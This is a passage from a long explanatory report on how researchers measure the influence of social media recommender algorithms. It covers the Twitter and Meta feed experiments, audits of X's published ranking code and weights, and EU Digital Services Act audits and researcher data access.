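Twitter had a better baseline than outside researchers could build, because when it introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared them with a sample of 4% of users who had the ranked feed. The two groups contained about 11.6 million and 46.5 million people, according to The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds*.

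The researchers measured amplification, which compares the share of each group that saw at least one tweet from a given politician or party:

amplification = (share reached with ranking ÷ share reached without ranking − 1) × 100%

For example, if a party's tweets reached 10% of the group without ranking and 20% with it, the tweets' amplification would be 100%. From April to August 2020, amplification was 112% for the British Labour Party and 176% for the Conservatives. The gap was larger in Canada, with 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. The main right-wing party had significantly higher amplification than the main left-wing one in all seven countries except Germany.

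For individual politicians, the researchers found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties each have two politicians, and ranking increases each politician's audience from 10 people to 20. If one party's politicians both reach the same 20 people and the other's reach 40 different people, the second party has twice the combined reach, even though all four politicians gained equally.

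The users without ranking had never had a personalised feed, so their follow lists were probably less affected by the algorithm than those of X users in 2023. But they could still see other automated recommendations on Twitter, and they followed people whose feeds were ranked. If the algorithm shows a Labour tweet to Marta's friend, who retweets it, Marta may see it in her chronological feed. The tweet then counts towards the party's reach without ranking.

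This makes the algorithm's effect look smaller. In the example of 10% and 20%, suppose a fifth of the people in the unranked group who saw the party's tweets did so only because of such retweets. Without those retweets, the baseline would be 8%, and amplification would be 150% instead of 100%. Huszár and colleagues likewise expect their figures to underestimate the true effects.

Twitter also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the system changed partly because of the experiment. When Twitter published the results, it wrote that what people see depends on both the system's design and how they interact with it. It added that explaining the political difference would be much harder than measuring it.

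### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Andrew Guess and colleagues, a team of academics and Meta researchers, ran the best-known experiment of this kind during the 2020 US election. They studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, randomly moving some to chronological feeds for three months and leaving the others on the usual ranking. The results seemed to show that feed algorithms have no political effect.

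Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports that the chronological feeds contained more political and more untrustworthy content, and that people spent much less time on them, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* also reports no significant differences in users' knowledge of the news or in voter turnout.

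The results from X contradict those of the Meta experiment less than they first appear to. The Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off, which also did little on X. Neither team found an effect on how people felt about the opposing party. The effects on X came from switching the algorithm on, and they concerned current issues such as Ukraine and the investigations into Trump. Nobody appears to have tested switching the algorithm on for Facebook users, so it is unclear whether the platforms differ.

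When Meta replaced users' ranked Facebook feeds with chronological ones, those users spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, according to Fortune (2023). The experiment therefore compared Meta's algorithm with a chronological feed plus extra recommendations from other companies.

Facebook's ranking algorithm changed during the experiment by Guess and colleagues, who had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible. Using different data from Meta, they found that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. They concluded that the emergency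 measures may explain a considerable part of the 40.9% difference, and that the standard algorithm may have protected users less than readers had assumed.

In their reply, Guess and colleagues said they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and their overall conclusions still stood. Their paper had warned that a different ranking system might give different results. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced them publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much.

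A rough calculation, which is not in either paper, suggests that both sides are partly right. If the emergency measures cut untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24% throughout the experiment, the standard algorithm would still have shown about 22% less of it than the chronological feed. The gap would be larger if the cut applied only after election day. But the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, so this is only an illustration. It also covers only what people saw, not how the standard algorithm would have affected their attitudes.

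Facebook's current feed may be different again. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes a later shift. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) notes that Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025.

An experiment can change a recommender system even if the company's engineers don't modify it. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities telling people to go to bed. The clips raised late-night use by 14.75%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. The researchers attribute this to the system learning from people's reactions that they liked celebrity videos and continuing to recommend more of them. People who return to an algorithmic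 feed after an experiment may therefore find that its recommendations have changed.

### Algorithms and friends on WeChat

Researchers can also compare an algorithm with recommendations from friends instead of a chronological feed. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (Huang, Ji and Lin, 2025) reports a two-week experiment of this kind, run in January 2022 with 2.14 million users of Top Stories, a section of the Chinese app WeChat. One group received articles chosen by the algorithm. The other two received articles that their friends had endorsed, most recent first, one with the friends' names and one without them.

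To compare how well each source led people to new topics, the researchers counted an article as novel if the user had not clicked on anything about its topic in the previous month. Friends supplied novel articles about 1.3% more often than the algorithm did. But among the articles people clicked on, novel ones were 2.8% more common with the algorithm than with friends' articles shown without names. Showing the friends' names also raised the novelty of what people clicked on, but by less than the algorithm did.

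The algorithm therefore narrowed the range of what people saw but slightly broadened the range of what they read. A study that measured only what people saw could have reached the opposite conclusion from one that measured only what they read.

Algorithms also influenced the friends' feeds. When a user ran out of articles from friends, WeChat filled the space with algorithmic recommendations, so the experiment probably underestimates the differences. Huang and colleagues describe the friends' recommendations as "purely peer-driven". That is true of how WeChat ordered them, but friends could endorse articles directly from their own Top Stories, where an algorithm may have suggested them.

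### Why an effect is not a share of decisions

Each of these experiments compares one system with one alternative, on a particular outcome over a particular period. The 0.12 measured on X doesn't mean that the algorithm made 12% of anyone's decisions. As in the TikTok tests, the algorithm ordered the whole feed, regardless of how much the content changed. The algorithmic feed's share of conservative posts was only 2.5 percentage points higher than the chronological feed's, while its share of posts from news outlets was 15.4 points lower.

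An effect can also be zero or negative, even when the algorithm makes every decision. If the algorithm happened to put posts in the same order as a chronological feed, switching it off would change nothing. On Twitter, some politicians reached fewer people with ranking than without it, so their amplification was negative, which a share of decisions can't be.

Most experiments also change the feeds of only a few people and leave the feeds of those around them unchanged. Cunningham (2023) calculates that the experiments on Facebook could rule out effects on dislike of the other party larger than about 0.03 standard deviations. By comparison, this dislike grew by 1.1 standard deviations in the United States over 40 years. He estimates that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what these short experiments detect, because the experiments leave out years of use and the influence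 of friends. He still doubts that social media caused most of the growth in dislike, partly because that growth began long before Facebook existed.

Finally, effects don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose Marta sees the street musician's clip because a friend reposted it and the algorithm then moved it to the top of her feed. If either hadn't happened, she would have missed the clip, so the friend and the algorithm each account for the whole effect, for a total of 200%. An index like Sahoo's requires a rule for splitting the credit, which no experiment can supply.

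## X's published code: what reading the algorithm reveals

The experiments on X measured how its algorithm changed feeds and opinions, but not which part of the system caused these changes. For example, the algorithmic feed contained less news, which could be due to an engineer's rule, a model's prediction or a filter. X was the first very large online platform to publish its recommender in such detail, so researchers can look for the cause in its code.

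When X first published its recommendation code in March 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, said anyone would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Messing's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* described the release as highly redacted and incomplete. X made only two substantial updates to it, in July 2023 and September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer audited the second update and published their results in November 2026. Meanwhile, X had put newer code in a separate repository, and some of it fills gaps that the audit found.

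### Reading 615,000 lines backwards

The audited code runs to about 615,000 lines, spread over dozens of services. Even someone who read all of it would miss the settings that X keeps elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer therefore worked backwards from what users see:

1. They listed the components that X publicly describes as active or new, such as those that use Grok, its large language model.
2. They started at the code that assembles the timeline and followed its connections to each component.
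3. They checked that the current product can reach the component, and set aside code that nothing calls.
4. They traced each piece of information the component uses to its source, until the trail ended in the repository or left it.
5. They graded the component and recorded anything missing.

When X rebuilt the feed in 2025, it left three older versions of the feed's code in the repository. They refer to 36 settings that the repository no longer defines. Without the third step, an auditor could easily make the serious mistake of reporting these settings as secret, even though X had published all their names and default values in July 2023.

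The four grades describe how much an outsider can learn about a component:

| Grade | What an outsider can learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | What it does, and with what settings | The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
| Parameter-dependent | What it does, but not how strongly | The reduction for posts from unfollowed accounts |
| Interface only | That X calls another system, and what comes back | Grok's labels for each post |
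| Opaque | Only its name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which can get extra routes into feeds |

### A stranger's reply

Bekavac and Mayer illustrate the grades with a reply whose author has a paid blue checkmark, scored for a viewer who doesn't follow that author. Suppose the street musician replies to a fan on X, and the reply is a candidate for Marta's feed.

The musician's reply is one of about 1,700 candidates. It comes from a component that merges about 35 sources of posts from unfollowed accounts, but the release doesn't include the settings that turn these sources on and off. The reply passes the 48-hour rule, which readers can inspect in full. The system then looks up the musician's checkmark and a score for how well the post matches Marta's interests, both of which come from services outside the release.

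Next, a model called Navi predicts the chances of 15 reactions, and the system combines them into a weighted score. It then multiplies the score by 0.75 because Marta doesn't follow the musician, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply. With these default values, the reply keeps 56.25% of its score. To rank equally with an original post from someone Marta follows, it would need a score 78% higher before the reductions.

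### Why the code can't supply an algorithmic share

The audited release contains 30 ranking weights, all with a default value of zero. These defaults would give every post the same score of zero. X loads the real weights while the system is running and can use different ones for different groups of users.

The weights are one of 13 missing components that the running code needs. Others include the ranking models, the prompts behind Grok's labels, the process that selects evergreen posts, the switches that turn features on or off, and the entire product behind a video carousel in the feed. Ten of the 13 fall into the two least inspectable grades.

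Even a complete release of X's algorithm would not show what people saw. The share of a user's feed that comes from accounts they don't follow depends on whom they follow, what those accounts posted that day and how the model expects the user to react. The mix of posts in the candidate pool is a poor estimate of that share. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the 2023 system as drawing about half of its roughly 1,500 candidates from followed accounts, but users see only the fraction of candidates that the ranking selects.

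The code does reveal a control that people at X can use to change the share. Suppose Marta's feed has five places. The posts from accounts she follows score 10, 8, 6, 5 and 3, and those from strangers score 13, 9, 7, 4 and 2. The result depends on the factor that X applies to strangers' posts:

| Factor for strangers' posts | Strangers' posts in the top five | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no reduction) | 3 | 60% |
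| 0.75 | 2 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20% |

The model's predictions are the same in every row. An engineer could therefore triple the share of recommended posts by changing one number. This number is 0.75 in the audited release, but X can override it, so its live value was unknown.

### From classifiers to Grok's labels

The 2023 release included a conventional classifier trained to sort abusive posts into eight categories that X had named. X withheld the trained model, but a researcher with access to it could have studied which posts it classified as abusive. In the 2025 version, Grok can attach 13 annotations to each post. Four filters use them to remove gore, adult content, spam and violence. Other annotations feed into the ranking model and into one of the factors that adjust its scores. All of this is off by default, and the release doesn't show whether X had turned it on.

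The release also does not define "spam", "low quality" or "slop", and names alone can mislead. For example, Bekavac and Mayer cite files that a third party posted from Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, in which a "safety blocklist" included the websites of The New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

Another annotation records whether a post is left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses it only for metrics, and the auditors found no filter or ranking component that uses it in the release. The code can log how many posts of each kind a user receives, but this is also off by default. Gauthier and colleagues had to collect similar information from volunteers' browsers.

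Publishing Grok's prompts would help auditors, but it wouldn't make the labels reproducible, because a language model can label the same post differently on a second run. X stores each label after Grok produces it, so auditors would also need those stored labels to explain a past decision.

Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* raises the concern that political preferences can now sit inside the trained ranking model instead of in readable code. If insults attract replies, a model trained on replies may learn to favour insults without any engineer writing a rule to do so. This is plausible, but researchers can't confirm it by reading the code. They would have to test the model or observe the feed.

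Other platforms are moving in the same direction. Zuckerberg told investors in January 2026 that Meta was working on merging language models with the recommenders for Facebook, Instagram, Threads and its ads. Susan Li said Meta was also building new recommendation models that would run on top of language models and use their general knowledge and reasoning to infer people's interests. Such a system might contain few explicit rules for an auditor to read.

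### The newer code

In January 2026 X published a rewritten recommender that ranks all posts with a model based on Grok's architecture. Musk promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* notes that a version released in May still lacked the numerical weights. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse the new repository because they began their work before it appeared and X's help pages still referred to the old one.

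On 13 August 2026 X added the weights, much of its filtering code, and the code that trains and runs its ranking model, now called Phoenix. The release made the published codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the weights. The table applies five of them to invented predictions for one post:

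| Reaction | Weight | Predicted chance for Marta | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 |
| Copy the link to share it | 20 | 0.25% | 0.050 |
| Press "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.022 |
| Report the post | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
| Total | | | 0.105 |

After the release, some readers concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. X's developers added a correction the next day. The weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will react, not the number of people who have reacted, and a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like. In the table, the chance of a report lowers a post's score by about half as much as the chance of a like raises it.

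If Marta doesn't follow the author, the total falls to 0.079, because the published factor for strangers' posts is again 0.75. X also ranks an author's repeated posts lower and can lift new posts by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers to around 15th or 16th place in a feed. This boost works much like the broadcaster's rule for regional news.

The August release therefore fills two of the most important gaps in the audit, the weights and the factor for strangers' posts, but it doesn't let outsiders calculate an algorithmic share. According to an anonymous guide to the repository, *What's missing*, X still withholds the trained version of Phoenix, the prompts for its labelling system, the advertising auction and several cut-offs. Outsiders can train a small version of Phoenix on X's synthetic data, but it won't rank posts for Marta the way X does.

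The published values also change quickly. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, reports that by December the weight for "Not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72. The weight for a like had also risen, to 0.708, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to 79. Mick reads each release with the help of an AI model, and nobody appears to have checked the account independently. Mick also reports that the main feed now includes posts from unfollowed accounts only if they are original. If so, the musician's reply would no longer reach Marta.

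Even large changes in the weights may hardly affect a feed. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking system and ran it on posts about the 2024 US election. They replaced the old weights with those from August 2026, including a cut in the reply weight from 13.5 to 5. The order of the posts barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.995, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is probably because posts that are likely to get replies tend to be likely to get other reactions too. Li and Gao had to train their own prediction model, so the real system might respond differently.

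### Who decides when people and models share the work

Li and Gao call the weights "a judgment made by the platform", in contrast to the model's forecasts. Grok's labels make this distinction less clear. Suppose a band writes "Reply with your favourite song!" The ranking model predicts that Marta will reply, and the engineers' weight makes a reply valuable. But Mick describes a new rule under which predicted replies don't count if the labelling system marks a post as fishing for them. A language model judges whether the band's question is bait or friendly conversation, using criteria that X hasn't published. X's staff still chose to have such a label and attach the penalty to it. Mick couldn't confirm that the rule is active, because its final switch isn't in the public code.

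X's engineers changed the weights several times during the autumn, but Sahoo's index wouldn't reflect those changes, whether or not it counted design as human control. A more informative test would change one component at a time and count how many places in people's feeds get a different post. In the example with five places, raising the factor from 0.75 to 1 replaces one post. Turning off a Grok label or swapping the ranking model would give comparable numbers for those components. Like the effects in the feed experiments, these numbers wouldn't have to add up to 100%, but they would show where a decision by staff makes the most difference. X could run this test today, but outsiders would need the trained model and the stored labels.

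### The case for publishing code

A code release can rule out false claims. In the March 2023 code, X multiplied the scores of authors with a paid checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer found that these explicit boosts no longer run in the 2025 code, so it would be wrong to cite the 2023 version as evidence that X still applies them. The checkmark remains an input to the ranking model, however, so it could still help or hurt an author.

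With this finding, regulators and researchers can ask for specific evidence, such as the model's scores for matched posts that differ only in whether the author has a checkmark. A company can respond with a general assurance when asked whether its algorithm favours paying users, but it would be harder to answer a request for these scores that way. Based on the audit, regulators and researchers can also ask for the criteria X used to select evergreen posts and a sample of the posts it selected.

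Bekavac and Mayer name four kinds of material that would close most of the gaps:

- Documentation for the language model's labels, including prompts, training objectives and accuracy for each label.
- The live values of weights and switches, including those for experimental groups.
- A list of which parts of the code the product actually uses.
- Releases that keep pace with the live system, so that auditors can date their findings.

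X has since provided much of the second item. The frequent updates that Mick describes are a step towards the fourth item. The first item would matter most for Grok's labels.

Publishing the code can also help people game the system. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* raised this risk after the first release, and Mick's summary of the code also serves as advice for people who want more reach, including spammers. This risk is a reasonable argument for withholding some spam thresholds, but a weaker one for withholding the definition of a political label.

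Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026 Musk promised to open the whole codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to check that it matches the live system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). No results of such a check appear to have been published. X is testing a tool that lets some users download a monthly summary of the labels on their accounts and posts, which Social Media Today describes as a way to look for hidden restrictions. Users can learn from it whether X has labelled them, but not how many people would have seen their posts without the labels. A third party with full access could test whether the published code matches the live system by running both on the same candidate posts for the same users and comparing the resulting feeds.

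## Audits and data access under the EU's Digital Services Act

X chose which parts of its recommender to publish, and when. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires about 25 of the largest platforms to explain their ranking, offer an alternative feed, pay for a yearly audit and give researchers access to some of their data. The law is the largest attempt so far to audit recommenders across platforms. It has produced thousands of pages of reports, but apparently no comparable figures for how much of what people see is selected by an algorithm.

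### The duties that apply to recommenders

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 27 | Describe the recommender's main parameters in plain language, explain their relative importance, and make any choice of feeds easy to reach |
| 34 | Assess systemic risks, including those that the recommender creates or worsens |
| 35 | Reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures |
| 37 | Pay an independent auditor to check compliance every year |
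| 38 | Offer at least one feed option not based on profiling |
| 40 | Give regulators and approved researchers access to data |

Article 27 covers online platforms in general, while the other articles apply only to very large platforms and search engines. The systemic risks that Peers (2026) lists in *Digital Services Act* include the spread of illegal content and harm to human rights, elections, public health and children.

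Article 38 gives Marta some control by letting her switch to a feed that ignores her personal history. The EDPB adds in its September 2026 guidelines that platforms should present the options equally and shouldn't nudge users towards the profiled one. They should also stop collecting data to profile her while the feed without profiling is on. But that feed can still be algorithmic, and software would still pick every video if every TikTok user switched to it. It might rank videos by popularity, for example, and TikTok's auditor noted that TikTok's version uses location.

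None of these duties requires a platform to publish the share of items its recommender selects. The explanation of the main parameters can be accurate without containing a number, and so broad that it would describe almost any recommender. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* reports that TikTok told its auditor "main parameters" meant broad categories of signals, namely information about the user, the content and the user's interactions.

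The law also leaves out some of the services that matter most for culture. Deezer, which has the clearest published record of who picks the music, appears far too small to have these duties.

### What the paid audits found

The first audits appeared in late 2024 and covered 19 services. Every report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact (2026), a journal whose article reviews the first two years of audits. The auditors used very different methods to check whether users could change their recommendations:

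| Service | How the auditor checked the feed options |
|---|---|
| YouTube | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings |
| Facebook and Instagram | Confirmed that the option existed and was easy to reach |
| Pinterest | Read model documentation and code |
| Snapchat | Read the code behind the setting, and model documentation |
| TikTok | Examined the design of the options and how they worked |
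| X | Cut back planned tests because experts were unavailable |

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compared the audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. YouTube's auditor, EY, did the most direct test and concluded that the settings influenced the recommender's main parameters, but did not report how much. Its conclusion would be true whether a setting changed 1 video in 50 or 49 in 50. Kaplan's team measured how much pressing "Not Interested" changed a TikTok feed.

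EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in method and conclusions. Meta owns both apps and may use similar settings and paperwork for them, which could explain the similarity. But during the audited period, Instagram relied much more on recommendations than Facebook's feed did. An auditor who checks only that a setting exists will reach the same result for both apps despite this difference.

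TikTok's auditor, KPMG, was more candid and said it could not confirm that the feed options had worked properly throughout the period, because "we could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to the recommender. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. KPMG was right not to approve what it couldn't check, but its caution makes TikTok look worse than its competitors, even if their feed options worked no better.

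The auditors also used different definitions, many of which came from the platforms. The DSA requires feed options to be "directly and easily accessible". For Pinterest, that meant a pop-up on the homepage and a choice within one click. Snap, which owns Snapchat, defined "easily accessible" as available to all users. TikTok's definition is blacked out in the published report. Two platforms could therefore both pass even if one makes its option much harder to find.

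### How X changed its auditor

Platforms choose and pay their auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that FTI Consulting was the only first-year auditor to give negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. FTI found basic gaps in X's assessment of its recommender. X limits the reach of borderline posts instead of removing them, and FTI criticised it for treating this policy only as a safeguard when it could also create risks.

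X declined to follow FTI's recommendations. It argued that the European Commission was still investigating the same duties, that their meaning was uncertain, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. X then hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on the matters under investigation.

BDO was following guidance from an industry group that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group says it gave this guidance because the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Both concerns are understandable, but auditors who act on them give no conclusion on the duties where the Commission already suspects a problem.

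This silence may also affect the overall statistics. Compact reports that negative opinions fell from 11% in the first year to 6% in the second, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. The rest were positive with comments. These three categories add up to 100% in both years, so they apparently exclude duties on which the auditor gave no opinion. If auditors gave negative opinions on 11 of 100 duties one year, then gave no opinion on five of those 11 the next, the negative share would fall to 6 out of 95, or about 6%, even if no platform had improved. Real improvements may explain some of the drop, and the second year's audits also covered a different set of services.

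Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports by late 2025, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. Scott and Jahangir describe how, in the 2026 reports, FTI found that Pornhub was failing to protect minors for the second year in a row. FTI rejected the company's argument that checking ages across the site would push people towards less safe alternatives.

### What the risk reports measure

Platforms also publish their own risk assessments, which could in principle contain the figures that the audits lack. The campaign groups Liberties and EPD reviewed the second round and found no baselines, amplification rates, counterfactual analysis or indicators of how varied people's feeds were. They concluded that recommenders were the hardest part of systemic risk to assess from the reports.

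The 2026 round, which was still incomplete at the start of December, focuses more on other subjects. Scott and Jahangir traced four topics through the filings of 12 services: the EU's guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI and scams. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. This figure covers AI's role in making videos and doesn't measure its role in selecting them. It also leaves out any AI-generated videos that TikTok failed to label, so it can't be used to calculate the share of AI-generated videos on the platform.

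### A researcher's request, step by step

Article 40 offers a way to get figures that companies don't publish. Suppose a sociologist in Utrecht wants to know what share of the posts Instagram shows in each EU country comes from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. Meta has its European base in Ireland, so the decision belongs to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. The same regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in September 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Her request would go through these steps:

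1. She checks whether public data would be enough. If so, she applies directly to Meta under Article 40(12). Public posts don't record who saw them, so she needs non-public data under Article 40(4).
2. She applies to the Dutch regulator or directly to the Irish one. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions. She has to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, keep the data secure, show that she needs the data and the period requested, study systemic risks in the EU, and publish her results free of charge.
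3. If she applied in the Netherlands, the Dutch regulator gives a non-binding opinion and forwards the application.
4. The Irish regulator makes a full assessment and decides whether to designate her as a vetted researcher.
5. If it does, it sends Meta a "reasoned request" for the data. Meta can ask for changes, enter mediation or appeal.
6. Once they have settled the terms, Meta provides access. The regulator can withdraw it later if she no longer meets the conditions.

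The fifth and sixth steps come from *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a summary by the Irish law firm Matheson for companies that may receive such requests. To compare ten platforms, the sociologist would need ten applications. She would also have to explain why the origin of Instagram posts is a systemic risk. She might manage this for political news by pointing to elections, but it would be harder for songs or comedy clips, even though those are a large part of culture.

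In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their failed request for TikTok data on how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and were refused on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later. The application failed five of the seven conditions. The regulator wanted stronger evidence of independence and data security, a better justification for the data and time frames, and a clearer account of what the team would publish.

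The fifth failure was that the researchers, who worked full-time at two Dutch universities, didn't prove their status because they had submitted documents in a language the Irish regulator doesn't accept. They accept much of the blame and advise others to treat a request as a legal procedure and get help from their university's lawyers and security staff. The advice is sensible, but it favours large universities that can spare those people.

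By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). No researcher had yet obtained access, according to a Commission official cited in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). In mid-September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators still hadn't approved any requests, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (2026). No later approval appears to be public. There also seems to be no official count of refusals, although the refusal of Goanta and Iamnitchi's request is well documented.

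Researchers have had more success with public data, though success varies by platform. According to Bruns, X rejects about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three-quarters. These rates don't measure openness very well, because application forms differ and approval doesn't guarantee good data. Goanta and Iamnitchi call TikTok's research interface "mysteriously incomplete and buggy".

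Applicants must know which data to request. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Weller described these as superficial. Researchers have also asked for the results of platforms' internal experiments, which could be more useful than raw logs for measuring a recommender's effect.

### The cases against X and TikTok

Under the DSA, the European Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It issued its first such fine on 5 December 2025, charging X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, two years after opening the case. At that point, the Commission was still investigating how X manages systemic risks and had not yet ruled on whether its recommender was dangerous.

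On 6 November 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's For You feed breaches the DSA through a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed offers more of one kind of video the more a user interacts with it. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the Commission argues that this can harm people, especially children and vulnerable adults, when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

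Kaplan's test accounts support the first part of the Commission's argument, since their feeds quickly shifted towards whatever they watched. But the experiment can't settle the dispute, because the accounts watched cooking, fitness and betting videos, and TikTok says it treats sensitive themes differently. Its "dispersion models" are supposed to prevent long runs of similar videos that are acceptable individually but may cause problems when watched in large numbers.

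Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, looked in TikTok's 2025 risk report for evidence that its dispersion models work. In the report, TikTok rates the risk from a broad group of online engagement problems as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. It doesn't disclose how much repetition the models allow. To support the lower rating, TikTok cites removals of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the dispersion models deal with videos that don't break the rules, so these removals aren't evidence that the models work.

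TikTok could provide better evidence with a holdback. It could turn off the dispersion models for a small group of adults, count how many of their next 200 videos dealt with the same sensitive theme, and compare that with the count for other adults. Deliberately exposing people to more of this content would raise ethical problems, which TikTok could avoid by using test accounts. TikTok would have a good answer to the Commission if the models cut the average from 60 videos to 10, but not if they cut it only to 55. The Commission's findings are preliminary, so TikTok can still contest them or offer binding changes to avoid a fine.

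### ChatGPT as a search engine

In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms. They have until the end of December to comply with the additional duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Weller called the label odd. ChatGPT searches the web, but the DSA has no category for very large AI services.

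The designation could help researchers study how assistants select news. Citations show which sources an answer used, but not which ones the system found and left out. Researchers could request records of those omitted sources under Article 40. It is less clear how auditors should apply rules written for feeds and search results. For example, a version of ChatGPT without profiling might not use a user's earlier conversations, but it would still select which facts to include.

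### Why outsiders still struggle to get data

Researchers used to have easier access to platform data. Twitter withdrew its free research interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024, as Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. X, formerly Twitter, now charges high fees for access. Researchers can still scrape public pages, but platforms' terms of service often forbid it, and the law is uncertain enough that Boutopoulou recommends a statutory safe harbour.

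Browser extensions, which researchers used to record feeds on YouTube and X, depend on the companies that make browsers. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) describes how Google, citing security and performance, restricted what extensions can do in Chrome. The change mainly affected ad blockers, and an extension that only saves what is on the screen may still work. Extensions also can't record what people see in phone apps.

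Platforms argue that their data are sensitive and that researchers might handle them carelessly. The concern has some basis, since a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data through an academic's app in the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Researchers reply that the same companies regularly sell data to paying customers. This is a fair reply for public posts, but private viewing histories can reveal someone's health or sexuality even without a name. Requesting only national totals would avoid most of this risk, and totals are enough to calculate an algorithmic share.

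Trade secrets are harder to separate from the public interest because secrecy can cover much more than the details spammers could exploit. The Commission refused to release X's risk assessment to a journalist, citing a general presumption against disclosure. The European Ombudsman found this was maladministration because the Commission should have examined the document individually, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*.

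Companies can also go to court. Amazon and Zalando both challenged their designation as very large platforms, lost in the EU's General Court and appealed. Amazon also won a delay in publishing information about its advertisers, but a higher court overturned it. A platform that receives a reasoned request from the Irish regulator can appeal too. Nobody has tested this yet, but the data a researcher has permission to study could be several years old by the end of a long appeal.

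Meanwhile, the recommender keeps changing. If the recommended share of a feed rises steadily from 40% in January to 60% in December, an auditor who tests it only once, in June, will find about 50% and miss the rise. The platform's own explanations can't reliably replace testing. Solarova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. The feature that displayed these explanations had disappeared by the time they wrote their paper.

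### Access in the UK and the United States

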